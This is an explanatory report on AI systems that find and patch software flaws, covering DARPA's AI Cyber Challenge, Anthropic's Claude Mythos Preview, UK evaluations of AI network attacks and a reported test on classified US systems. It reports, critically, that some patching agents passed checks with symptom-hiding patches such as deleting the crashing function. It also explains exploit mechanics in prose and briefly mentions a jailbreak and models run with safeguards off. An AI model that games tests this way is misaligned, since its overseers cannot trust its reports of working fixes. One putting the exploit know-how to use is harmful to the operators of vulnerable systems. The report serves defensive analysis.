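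Atlantis accepted the first patch that passed its checks. This favoured agents that quickly produced poor patches, for example by deleting the function that crashed, so the team let its more careful agents try first. The team also ran, in parallel, agents that used different companies' models, so that a limit on one company's service would not stop them all.

Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, gave Buttercup a fixed workflow that divided each challenge into clearly defined steps and used language models only where conventional tools weren't good enough. Four agents handled patching in a set order. The first looked for the root cause, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the patch and the fourth examined any failures. The company believed that well-divided tasks didn't require the most expensive models, and it avoided models that reason at length before answering.

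Theori, whose scanner later found Copy Fail, gave its agents much more freedom. Its system, RoboDuck, kept a list of suspected flaws, and agents decided how to investigate, trigger and patch them. It could write a patch even without a crashing input, which helps when a mistake is obvious in the code but hard to trigger. Such patches are riskier because the system has nothing to test them against. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes before submitting one and took into account how well its other patches had done.

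### What the systems achieved

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. Some documents give lower percentages for the final because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.

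No single system came close to 54. The table shows each team's results, including real flaws, based on Zhang and colleagues' data.

| Team | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Patch accuracy | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
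| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 75.0% | 0.3 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 1.1 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The systems also found real flaws that the organisers didn't know about. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, including 12 that the systems had patched. The later figure is probably more complete. Team Atlanta's patch for one real flaw in PDFBox was identical to the one the maintainer adopted.

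DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, which seems too low. Andrew Carney, the competition's manager, says in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that this is the cost of one successful submission and that total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. At $152 each, there would have been about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 correct submissions that counted, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have included duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

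Total spending came to about $3,600 for each of the 99 correct patches, which includes the cost of finding the flaws but not of developing the systems. That is still cheap if the alternative is paying a specialist for a week or two of work.

### Why the scores are a poor measure of technique

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, largely because its system, Atlantis, kept working. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but both gained few points after about the middle of the final. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wireshark was the cause. Building it produced 47 harnesses of about 20.9 gigabytes each, almost a terabyte in total, which could fill the disks of a system that didn't manage its storage well. They can't be certain because the systems didn't log enough to show exactly what went wrong.

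Other teams had similar trouble. The computer that assigned Lacrosse's tasks ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner but finished sixth, mainly because a software error kept it from submitting patches properly. Even Atlantis failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files.

Systems also lost points over small details. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems tried the input only once and threw away a valid proof.

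Penalties for inaccurate submissions dropped Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points, mostly because its system, RoboDuck, submitted bursts of invalid work on a few challenges, while Trail of Bits lost only 0.6. The second-place prize was $3 million and the third-place prize was $1.5 million, so the errors cost Theori $1.5 million.

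Zhang and colleagues also tested how well simple methods would have done under ideal conditions. Besides running the fuzzer, they gave two patching agents a crashing input for every planted flaw. MultiRetrieval, a basic agent from Atlantis, correctly patched 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, patched 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied such methods reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

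This conclusion is fairly credible because several of the researchers belonged to Team Atlanta and had little reason to play down their own techniques. But the laboratory test was much easier than the contest, because the patching agents didn't have to find the flaws first or share computers with dozens of other tasks.

A high score shows that a system's methods worked, since it couldn't have earned the points otherwise, but a low score is much harder to interpret. 42-b3yond-6ug's score of 105 points, for instance, is almost no guide to how good its patching agent was. The contest also can't show whether combining many methods is better than using a fixed workflow or independent agents. That would require running the different methods on the same reliable platform with the same budget.

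The comparison also changes when cost is included. For every $1,000 spent, Theori earned 6.6 points, Trail of Bits 5.5 and Team Atlanta 3.8. Theori and Trail of Bits may have spent less partly because their systems stopped working, but Team Atlanta probably also paid a lot for the last few flaws it found.

The scores are more useful for judging whether a system could run unattended. A system that fills its disk after two days is of little use on an isolated military network where nobody is watching it. But engineers can fix a storage problem fairly easily, so the 2025 ranking is a weak guide to which design would do best today.

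### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if the program builds, passes its existing tests and no longer crashes on the input that triggered the flaw. A correct patch must also remove the underlying flaw and leave the program's intended behaviour unchanged. Software can check whether a patch is plausible, but usually not whether it is correct.

Suppose a function copies a row of pixels into a space of 100 bytes, and the proof of the flaw is an image with a 120-byte row. A patch that rejects only rows of exactly 120 bytes would stop this crash, but a 130-byte row would still cause one. DARPA might well catch this mistake by testing the patch against every team's proofs.

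Another patch might shorten every row to 100 bytes. This would prevent the crash but damage valid images with longer rows. The tests would reveal the damage only if they included such an image. A correct patch would reserve enough space for the whole row.

Zhang and colleagues had experts review the patches from their laboratory test that had passed all automatic checks. They found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong.

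Some patches hid the symptom. For example, agents often dealt with an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One stopped a crash in libavif, an image library, but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another fixed a flaw in Apache Commons Compress, which unpacks archives, but also changed the links inside the archives when it should only have checked them.

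Patches could also introduce new errors. In systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, an agent removed an instruction to free memory, so the program would gradually use more memory.

The best teams in the contest did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and submitted only the patches it was most confident in. These figures aren't fully comparable with those from the laboratory, because each team patched a different set of flaws. The more accurate systems generally did extra checks, such as testing a patch against several crashing inputs.

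The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at programming. Zhang and colleagues point to striking repair results from early 2026. The error rates are therefore probably out of date, but better models don't remove the need for good tests. Kim and colleagues note that bad patches often pass when a project has few tests. This could be a serious problem for custom military software if its tests are less thorough than those of popular open-source projects.

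Checking patches by hand is expensive. MultiRetrieval's patches cost $222 in model fees and Claude Code's cost $120, but reviewing each set took one person-week. If an AI system produces patches faster than experts can review them, the software's owner must either leave known flaws in place or install changes that nobody has properly checked. For software that controls a weapon, leaving the flaw and restricting access to the system may sometimes be safer than installing an unchecked patch.

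### What the systems found after the contest

Finding flaws in ordinary software is a better test than finding the realistic flaws planted for the contest, so DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, by March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite. They received $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

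The fourth-place team, FuzzingBrain, reports 62 flaws in 26 projects in its *Impact at a Glance*. The maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Some of the other 19 may be false alarms, but some may be real flaws that haven't been confirmed because maintainers have more reports than they can easily handle.

The teams had to change their systems for this work. A scoring program can accept a file of bytes as proof, but a maintainer needs a readable explanation of what is wrong. The systems also had to handle a wider range of inputs than in the contest, where every scored challenge came with harnesses. Newer models may need less elaborate systems, and Claude Mythos Preview found flaws with a much simpler setup.

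According to DARPA's *Open Source Archive*, all seven teams agreed to release their contest systems as open-source software, so anyone can run or improve them. Attackers can also use the parts that find and prove flaws and ignore the rest. Defenders may benefit more slowly because they still have to get a patch approved and installed.

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission.

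Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, where it works with the US health department. But the software in these devices usually comes as compiled code, which is harder for language models to analyse than source code, and the company had to build an entirely new system. Armed forces would face the same difficulty with old equipment if they had lost the source code or never received it from the contractor.

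## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for unknown flaws in widely used software

The teams in DARPA's competition spent two years building software around language models so that the models could find and patch flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published results from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that needed little more than a one-paragraph request. In a few weeks it had found thousands of suspected zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model was clearly much better than earlier ones at building exploits, but it's less clear that it was much better at finding flaws. Seven months later, maintainers had patched only a small share of what it found.

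Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

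### How the search worked

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. There they started the agent Claude Code with Mythos Preview as its model and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

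The agent then worked alone. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess, using a debugger if needed. If it found a flaw, it reported the flaw with an exploit and instructions for reproducing the problem. Otherwise, it reported that it had found nothing.

Agents given the same task would probably all report the same obvious flaw, so the researchers told each agent to concentrate on a different file. To avoid wasting money on unpromising files, they first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down the list.

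Another agent then reviewed each report to confirm that the flaw was "real and interesting". This step removed real flaws that would affect only one user in a million. Security professionals hired by Anthropic checked the most serious remaining reports before anyone contacted the maintainers. Anthropic promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it.

Until then, outsiders can't check most of the findings. Anthropic therefore published a hash of each report it referred to, the same kind of number people can use to check whether somebody has altered a model. When the full report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had that document in April. Nobody can judge the report's quality from the hash, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the file could be empty.

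Most of the flaws Anthropic described were memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm those automatically. It had earlier sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 flaws found by its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. A perfect record is less likely for flaws that don't cause a crash.

### A flaw that survived for 27 years

Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls. The most serious, now patched, was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that makes sure data sent over the internet arrive complete.

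Under TCP, the sender numbers the bytes and the receiver acknowledges them. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so that the sender has to resend only 11 to 14. The sender keeps a list of the gaps between acknowledged ranges. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the sender deletes any gap that the receiver has filled and adds any new gap to the end.

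The code had two errors. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start. This seems harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.

The second error occurred when an acknowledgement deleted the only gap on the list and also required a new one. The code would try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine would crash. This case looked impossible because no ordinary number could meet both of its conditions. The acknowledged range had to start at or before the beginning of the gap to delete it, and after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one.

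TCP's numbers, however, start again from zero after reaching their maximum, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD in effect decided which of two numbers was earlier by taking the shorter way round the clock, which works if they are close together. Suppose the gap starts at 1 o'clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 3 o'clock. Eight o'clock is five hours before 1 and five hours after 3, so the code would treat it as both earlier than 1 and later than 3. Because of the first error, the code did not reject such a distant number, so an attacker could trigger the second error and crash the machine remotely and repeatedly.

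A person who noticed either error alone had a good reason to ignore it. A fuzzer would probably have struggled too. Normal traffic already runs most of the code involved, so a fuzzer that favors inputs that run new code gets little feedback as it nears the flaw. It would have to send a very unusual number when the list had exactly one gap. The model could instead reason from the missing check to the case that looked impossible.

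Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that plays and converts video. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so much that they have written papers about how to do it. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, because it caused trouble only when a single frame had far more parts than a frame in any real video. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit.

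### What one flaw costs to find

Carlini and colleagues paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, which turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

An average run therefore cost about $20. If "several dozen" means 40, each finding cost about $500, which is ten times the headline figure. Someone who wanted this particular flaw should have expected to pay much more. If each run has a probability p of finding it, the expected cost is

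$20 / p

One success in a thousand runs suggests a p of around 0.001 and an expected cost of $20,000. (The estimate is very rough, since it rests on a single success.)

These sums cover only the model's fees, not the labor cost of checking the findings, contacting the maintainers and writing patches. Even so, $20,000 is a small price for searching an operating system that experts have been auditing for decades.

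### What Anthropic measured

The most quoted result comes from a test of writing exploits for Firefox. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla had patched these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

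This is strong evidence that the new model was far better at building exploits. But the 181 successes came from repeated attempts at a limited set of flaws, so they aren't 181 different ways into Firefox. The model also didn't have to find the flaws itself. Most importantly, the test used a stripped-down setup without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker would also need to get past the sandbox, which Mythos Preview did in at least one other case by combining four flaws in a browser.

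In the next test, the models had to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 5, the attacker has full control of what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

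Ten out of 7,000 is only 0.14%, but fuzzers had been searching these projects for years as part of Google's OSS-Fuzz programme. An attacker could also run the model many more times on one target. But an entry point in such a test feeds data straight into one part of a program. On a real server, other checks may stop the data before it reaches that part, so controlling the test program doesn't necessarily mean an attacker could control the server.

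Anthropic also tested how well the model judged severity. In 198 reports, reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. Anthropic hired the reviewers, and their agreement is weak evidence of whether a maintainer would consider a flaw urgent.

Later figures were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reported that reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had estimated.

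Maintainers were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some of this gap is expected, because Anthropic reports the flaws that look worst first, and many of the highest ratings from any imperfect judge will be too high. Maintainers may also have reasons to play a flaw down. Even so, a military buyer deciding which patches to test first shouldn't rely on the model's rating alone.

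### The British evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently, beginning with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

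Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real attack requires many steps across several computers, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network involves 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, where it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

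Ten attempts is a small number. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, an attacker can try more than once. If the rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%

In a defended network, though, each failure gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

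A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better in the AI Security Institute's tests, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By the end of the year other models had gone further. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke through the Zero Energy network in every completed run. Zero Energy is harder than the earlier networks because it has stronger security controls and its designers didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The result partly answers the objection that the April tests were too easy.

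### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The company has searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public count, which also includes flaws found by its other models. These are the figures that Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
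| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, or 1.7% of all candidates. The second percentage is a poor measure of their effort because they did not know about most of the candidates.

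The delay begins before maintainers get involved. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. The other 1,862 came through the security firms, which had confirmed more than three times that many flaws. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

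The 94% confirmation rate includes real flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the flawed code. A patch counts once the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches. Most flaws were still within the usual 90-day period, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded, with several asking the company to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out the slowest cases because it covers only flaws that had already been patched.

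Organisations fixed flaws faster when the code was their own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Companies using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who have to understand a stranger's report before they can act on it.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that about five months into the project, Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity also counted 245 withdrawn entries and took them as a reason to doubt the high confirmation rate. This point is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry can count as withdrawn merely because someone edited its text. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its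 reports were duplicates.

### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

On 14 June, more than 100 security experts signed an open letter about two later models, Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5, which Anthropic had taken offline after a US export order. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that the signatories called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for the same work.

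The signatories included the founder of OSS-Fuzz and a former NSA official responsible for AI. Many worked for companies that wanted the models back. SC Media reported that critics accused some signatories of having earlier presented Mythos as a threat. The letter argued more narrowly that the government had objected to a jailbreak that only got Fable to review code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a freely available Chinese model could do the same.

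The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true", and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its data.

The most careful attempt to settle the question is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level that the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

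Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, but people who thought otherwise had reasonable grounds. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models build exploits. There was no good test of finding flaws on which the leading models still had room to improve, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Compared with the 2025 baseline, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or free access and heavy publicity may have led companies to search harder. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget.

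Other evidence also suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE told the models where to look and what to look for, which removes the hardest part of the search.

Curl provides better evidence. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when they received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a low-severity security flaw, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that the model was finding more than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

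The experts' description therefore seems about right for finding flaws but wrong for exploiting them, at least in April. The ability to exploit flaws also helps with finding them, because a model can confirm a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. The internet company Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. With so many reports waiting for review, fewer false alarms may be more useful than a longer list of suspected flaws.

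### How quickly cheaper models caught up

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning. Every AI company is pursuing those improvements, and other models soon followed, as one would expect.

*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, August 2026) described tests by XBOW, a company that uses AI to break into web applications with the owners' permission. Six months earlier, cheaper models got lost on moderately complicated tasks, but most could now finish them. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws in XBOW's tests, compared with 40% for GPT-5.

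A cheap model doesn't have to match an expensive one on each attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expensive model succeeds half the time and costs $100 per attempt, while the cheap one succeeds 10% of the time and costs $5. For $100, an attacker can run the cheap model 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

Repeated attempts help only if the cheap model has some chance of success. A model that always gets lost will fail all 20 times, which is why the improvement since early 2026 mattered so much. The attacker also needs an automatic way to recognise success, which a working exploit provides.

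How people organise the agents can matter as much as which model they choose. Johnson describes an experiment in which Anthropic's agents searched 15 open-source projects. They found 21 flaws when they worked separately and 266 when they shared information, though the two searches used different amounts of computing.

XBOW's findings also don't fully match Epoch AI's. In XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview was excellent at finding flaws, especially when it had the source code, but less effective at exploiting them. The findings probably differ because XBOW tests websites, where a model learns a lot by interacting with the running site, while many of Epoch AI's tests involve memory errors in compiled programs.

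Open-weight models matter most for control because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that estimate by applying Epoch AI's index to China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time. In December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that another Chinese model had caught up with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had published the weights in November.

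Mythos 5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview. So Project Glasswing gave defenders a lead of roughly seven months, from April to November, over anyone with enough hardware to run a downloaded model. The simulated networks test breaking into a company more than finding new flaws, so the lead in finding flaws may have been somewhat longer or shorter.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Criminals already seem to be using AI to develop exploits without Mythos. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity at login, in a popular tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once.

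Google inferred the use of AI from the program itself, which had long, textbook-style explanatory comments and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a language model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google has "high confidence" that AI supported both steps and doesn't believe that its own model, Gemini, was involved.

The flaw was a logic error. The developer had added an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. A sanitizer would have missed it, but a model that can work out what the developer intended has a chance of noticing it.

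The attack seems to have done little harm. It required a valid password, Google got the flaw patched, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' mistakes had probably hindered it. The case shows that criminals can use AI for this purpose, but it does not yet show that they do it well or often.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run. They point out that people once worried fuzzers would help attackers, and fuzzers are now a basic tool of defence. Defenders have the source code, can search it before they release a program, and need to fix a flaw only once to protect everyone who updates. But the analogy is imperfect because a fuzzer produces a crash and the attacker must still do the hard work of building an exploit, while Mythos Preview can build the exploit too. Some Anthropic engineers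 with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

In the short run, attackers have the easier job. They need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders want to find every serious flaw, and must also write careful reports and make sure that patches break nothing else. If a usable finding costs about $500, the price won't stop many criminals.

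Attackers may not need zero-days. Mythos Preview built exploits given only a known flaw's catalogue number and the change that fixed it. One exploit, which gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch, the median in Verizon's data, would remain exposed for about six weeks after such an exploit was built. Google has also seen North Korean hackers send an AI model thousands of requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

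Patching hinders attackers more if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. If software contains so many flaws that the two rarely find the same ones, fixing a few thousand won't hinder attackers much. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so there is some overlap. This makes patching more worthwhile, but it also means that somebody else may already know about a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue.

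For now, whether an organisation gains from a model like Mythos Preview probably depends on how fast it can repair its software. Mozilla gains because it can fix hundreds of flaws and send the new version to its users almost at once. A volunteer with 50 unread reports may not gain, and the operator of an isolated military network, where patching is slow, may not either. The US government has nevertheless tried Mythos on some of its classified systems, though finding flaws there first is useful only if somebody can then fix them.

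## The test of Mythos on classified US systems

The public evidence about the US government's test of Mythos comes from two short statements. A senator repeated what a general had told him, and an anonymous official spoke to a news agency. Both said the model got results within hours, but the senator said it broke into classified systems, while the official said only that it found flaws in them.

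### Two accounts of the test

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks opponents' networks. Nobody from the NSA testified at the hearing. The Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from an industry association and three research institutes.

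Rudd hasn't confirmed the remark in public and presumably heard about the results from the people who ran the test, so the public has the story at third hand. Warner was also making a political argument rather than giving a technical report, though that doesn't make the claim false. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes a longer version of Warner's comments, in which Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic" and argues that the country can't rely on voluntary testing if the next such company is less ethical.

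The claim spread after The Economist quoted it, and some people on social media took it to mean that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, the article's author, replied that it would be a mistake to read the quote literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*, Joshi thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. The word "surely" suggests that he was making an informed guess.

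The official spoke to the Associated Press on 23 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies carried out the tests through Project Glasswing. The model found some flaws within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Dozens of later articles add little because they rely on the same two statements.

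It is unclear which version of Mythos the agencies tested. The Associated Press calls it just "Mythos", while Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* names Mythos 5. The same article reports that government specialists had been using Mythos since April. Anthropic released Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, two days before Warner spoke. Unless the agencies had early access to Mythos 5, they probably tested Mythos Preview.

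Nobody has published how many systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were or whether anyone has fixed them. "Almost all" could refer to ten systems or a thousand. Virtual Uncle believes the agencies used copies of their networks, and they may have, since a test on a live network could disrupt real work, but that is also a guess.

### From a flaw to control of a network

The two accounts describe different stages of an attack. For example, a server on a classified network might convert maps from one format to another. A model could read the server's code and find that a map with a very long title would overflow the space reserved for the title. It could then prove that the flaw exists by sending such a map and crashing the server.

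To exploit the flaw, the model must write a title that makes the server run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. Modern systems make this difficult, for example by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. If the exploit works, the attacker controls one program on one server. Taking over the network requires more steps, such as finding a password on that server, using it to log in elsewhere and getting an administrator's account. In the British simulation of a company network, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in only three of ten attempts.

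Warner's "broke into" could mean anything from exploiting one program in each system to controlling everything. The official said only that exploiting the flaws may have taken the model longer, not that it failed. If Mythos found a flaw after three hours and exploited it after 30, both accounts would be roughly right.

A tester also starts with access to the isolated network, which outside attackers lack, and may have a user account, network diagrams and source code. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams says classified networks give attackers very little to target because "you first have to get on the network".

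Williams is right that the test can't show how likely a break-in is. But tens of thousands of NSA employees sign in to the agency's internal network each morning, according to *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026). To get in, an opponent needs to recruit or trick only one of them, or to tamper with something a supplier delivers.

Isolation also makes it harder for an intruder to use AI. A program on an isolated network can't easily query a model outside, and a leading model is far too large to smuggle in unnoticed, so the opponent would have to prepare the exploit beforehand. That is easy for common products such as Linux, because anyone can get a copy and search it for flaws, but for custom military software the opponent would usually have to steal a copy first. Guarding source code is therefore more useful for custom software than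 for a product that anyone can buy.

Adrian Sanabria, another specialist quoted by IANS, argues that Mythos finds significant flaws only when an expert directs it. Anthropic's experience partly contradicts this, since engineers without security training got working exploits from it overnight, though experts had built the setup they used. The objection matters less here because both the NSA and the foreign intelligence services it worries about have plenty of experts.

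### Evidence that would settle the question

The testers' logs could be used to check which account is right. The relevant facts for each system are what access the model had at the start, when it confirmed its first flaw, when its first exploit worked, whether and when it gained an administrator's powers, and what people did to help. If the model had administrator control of most systems within a day, Warner's version would be close to literally true. If the logs recorded only confirmed flaws, the official's version would be more accurate.

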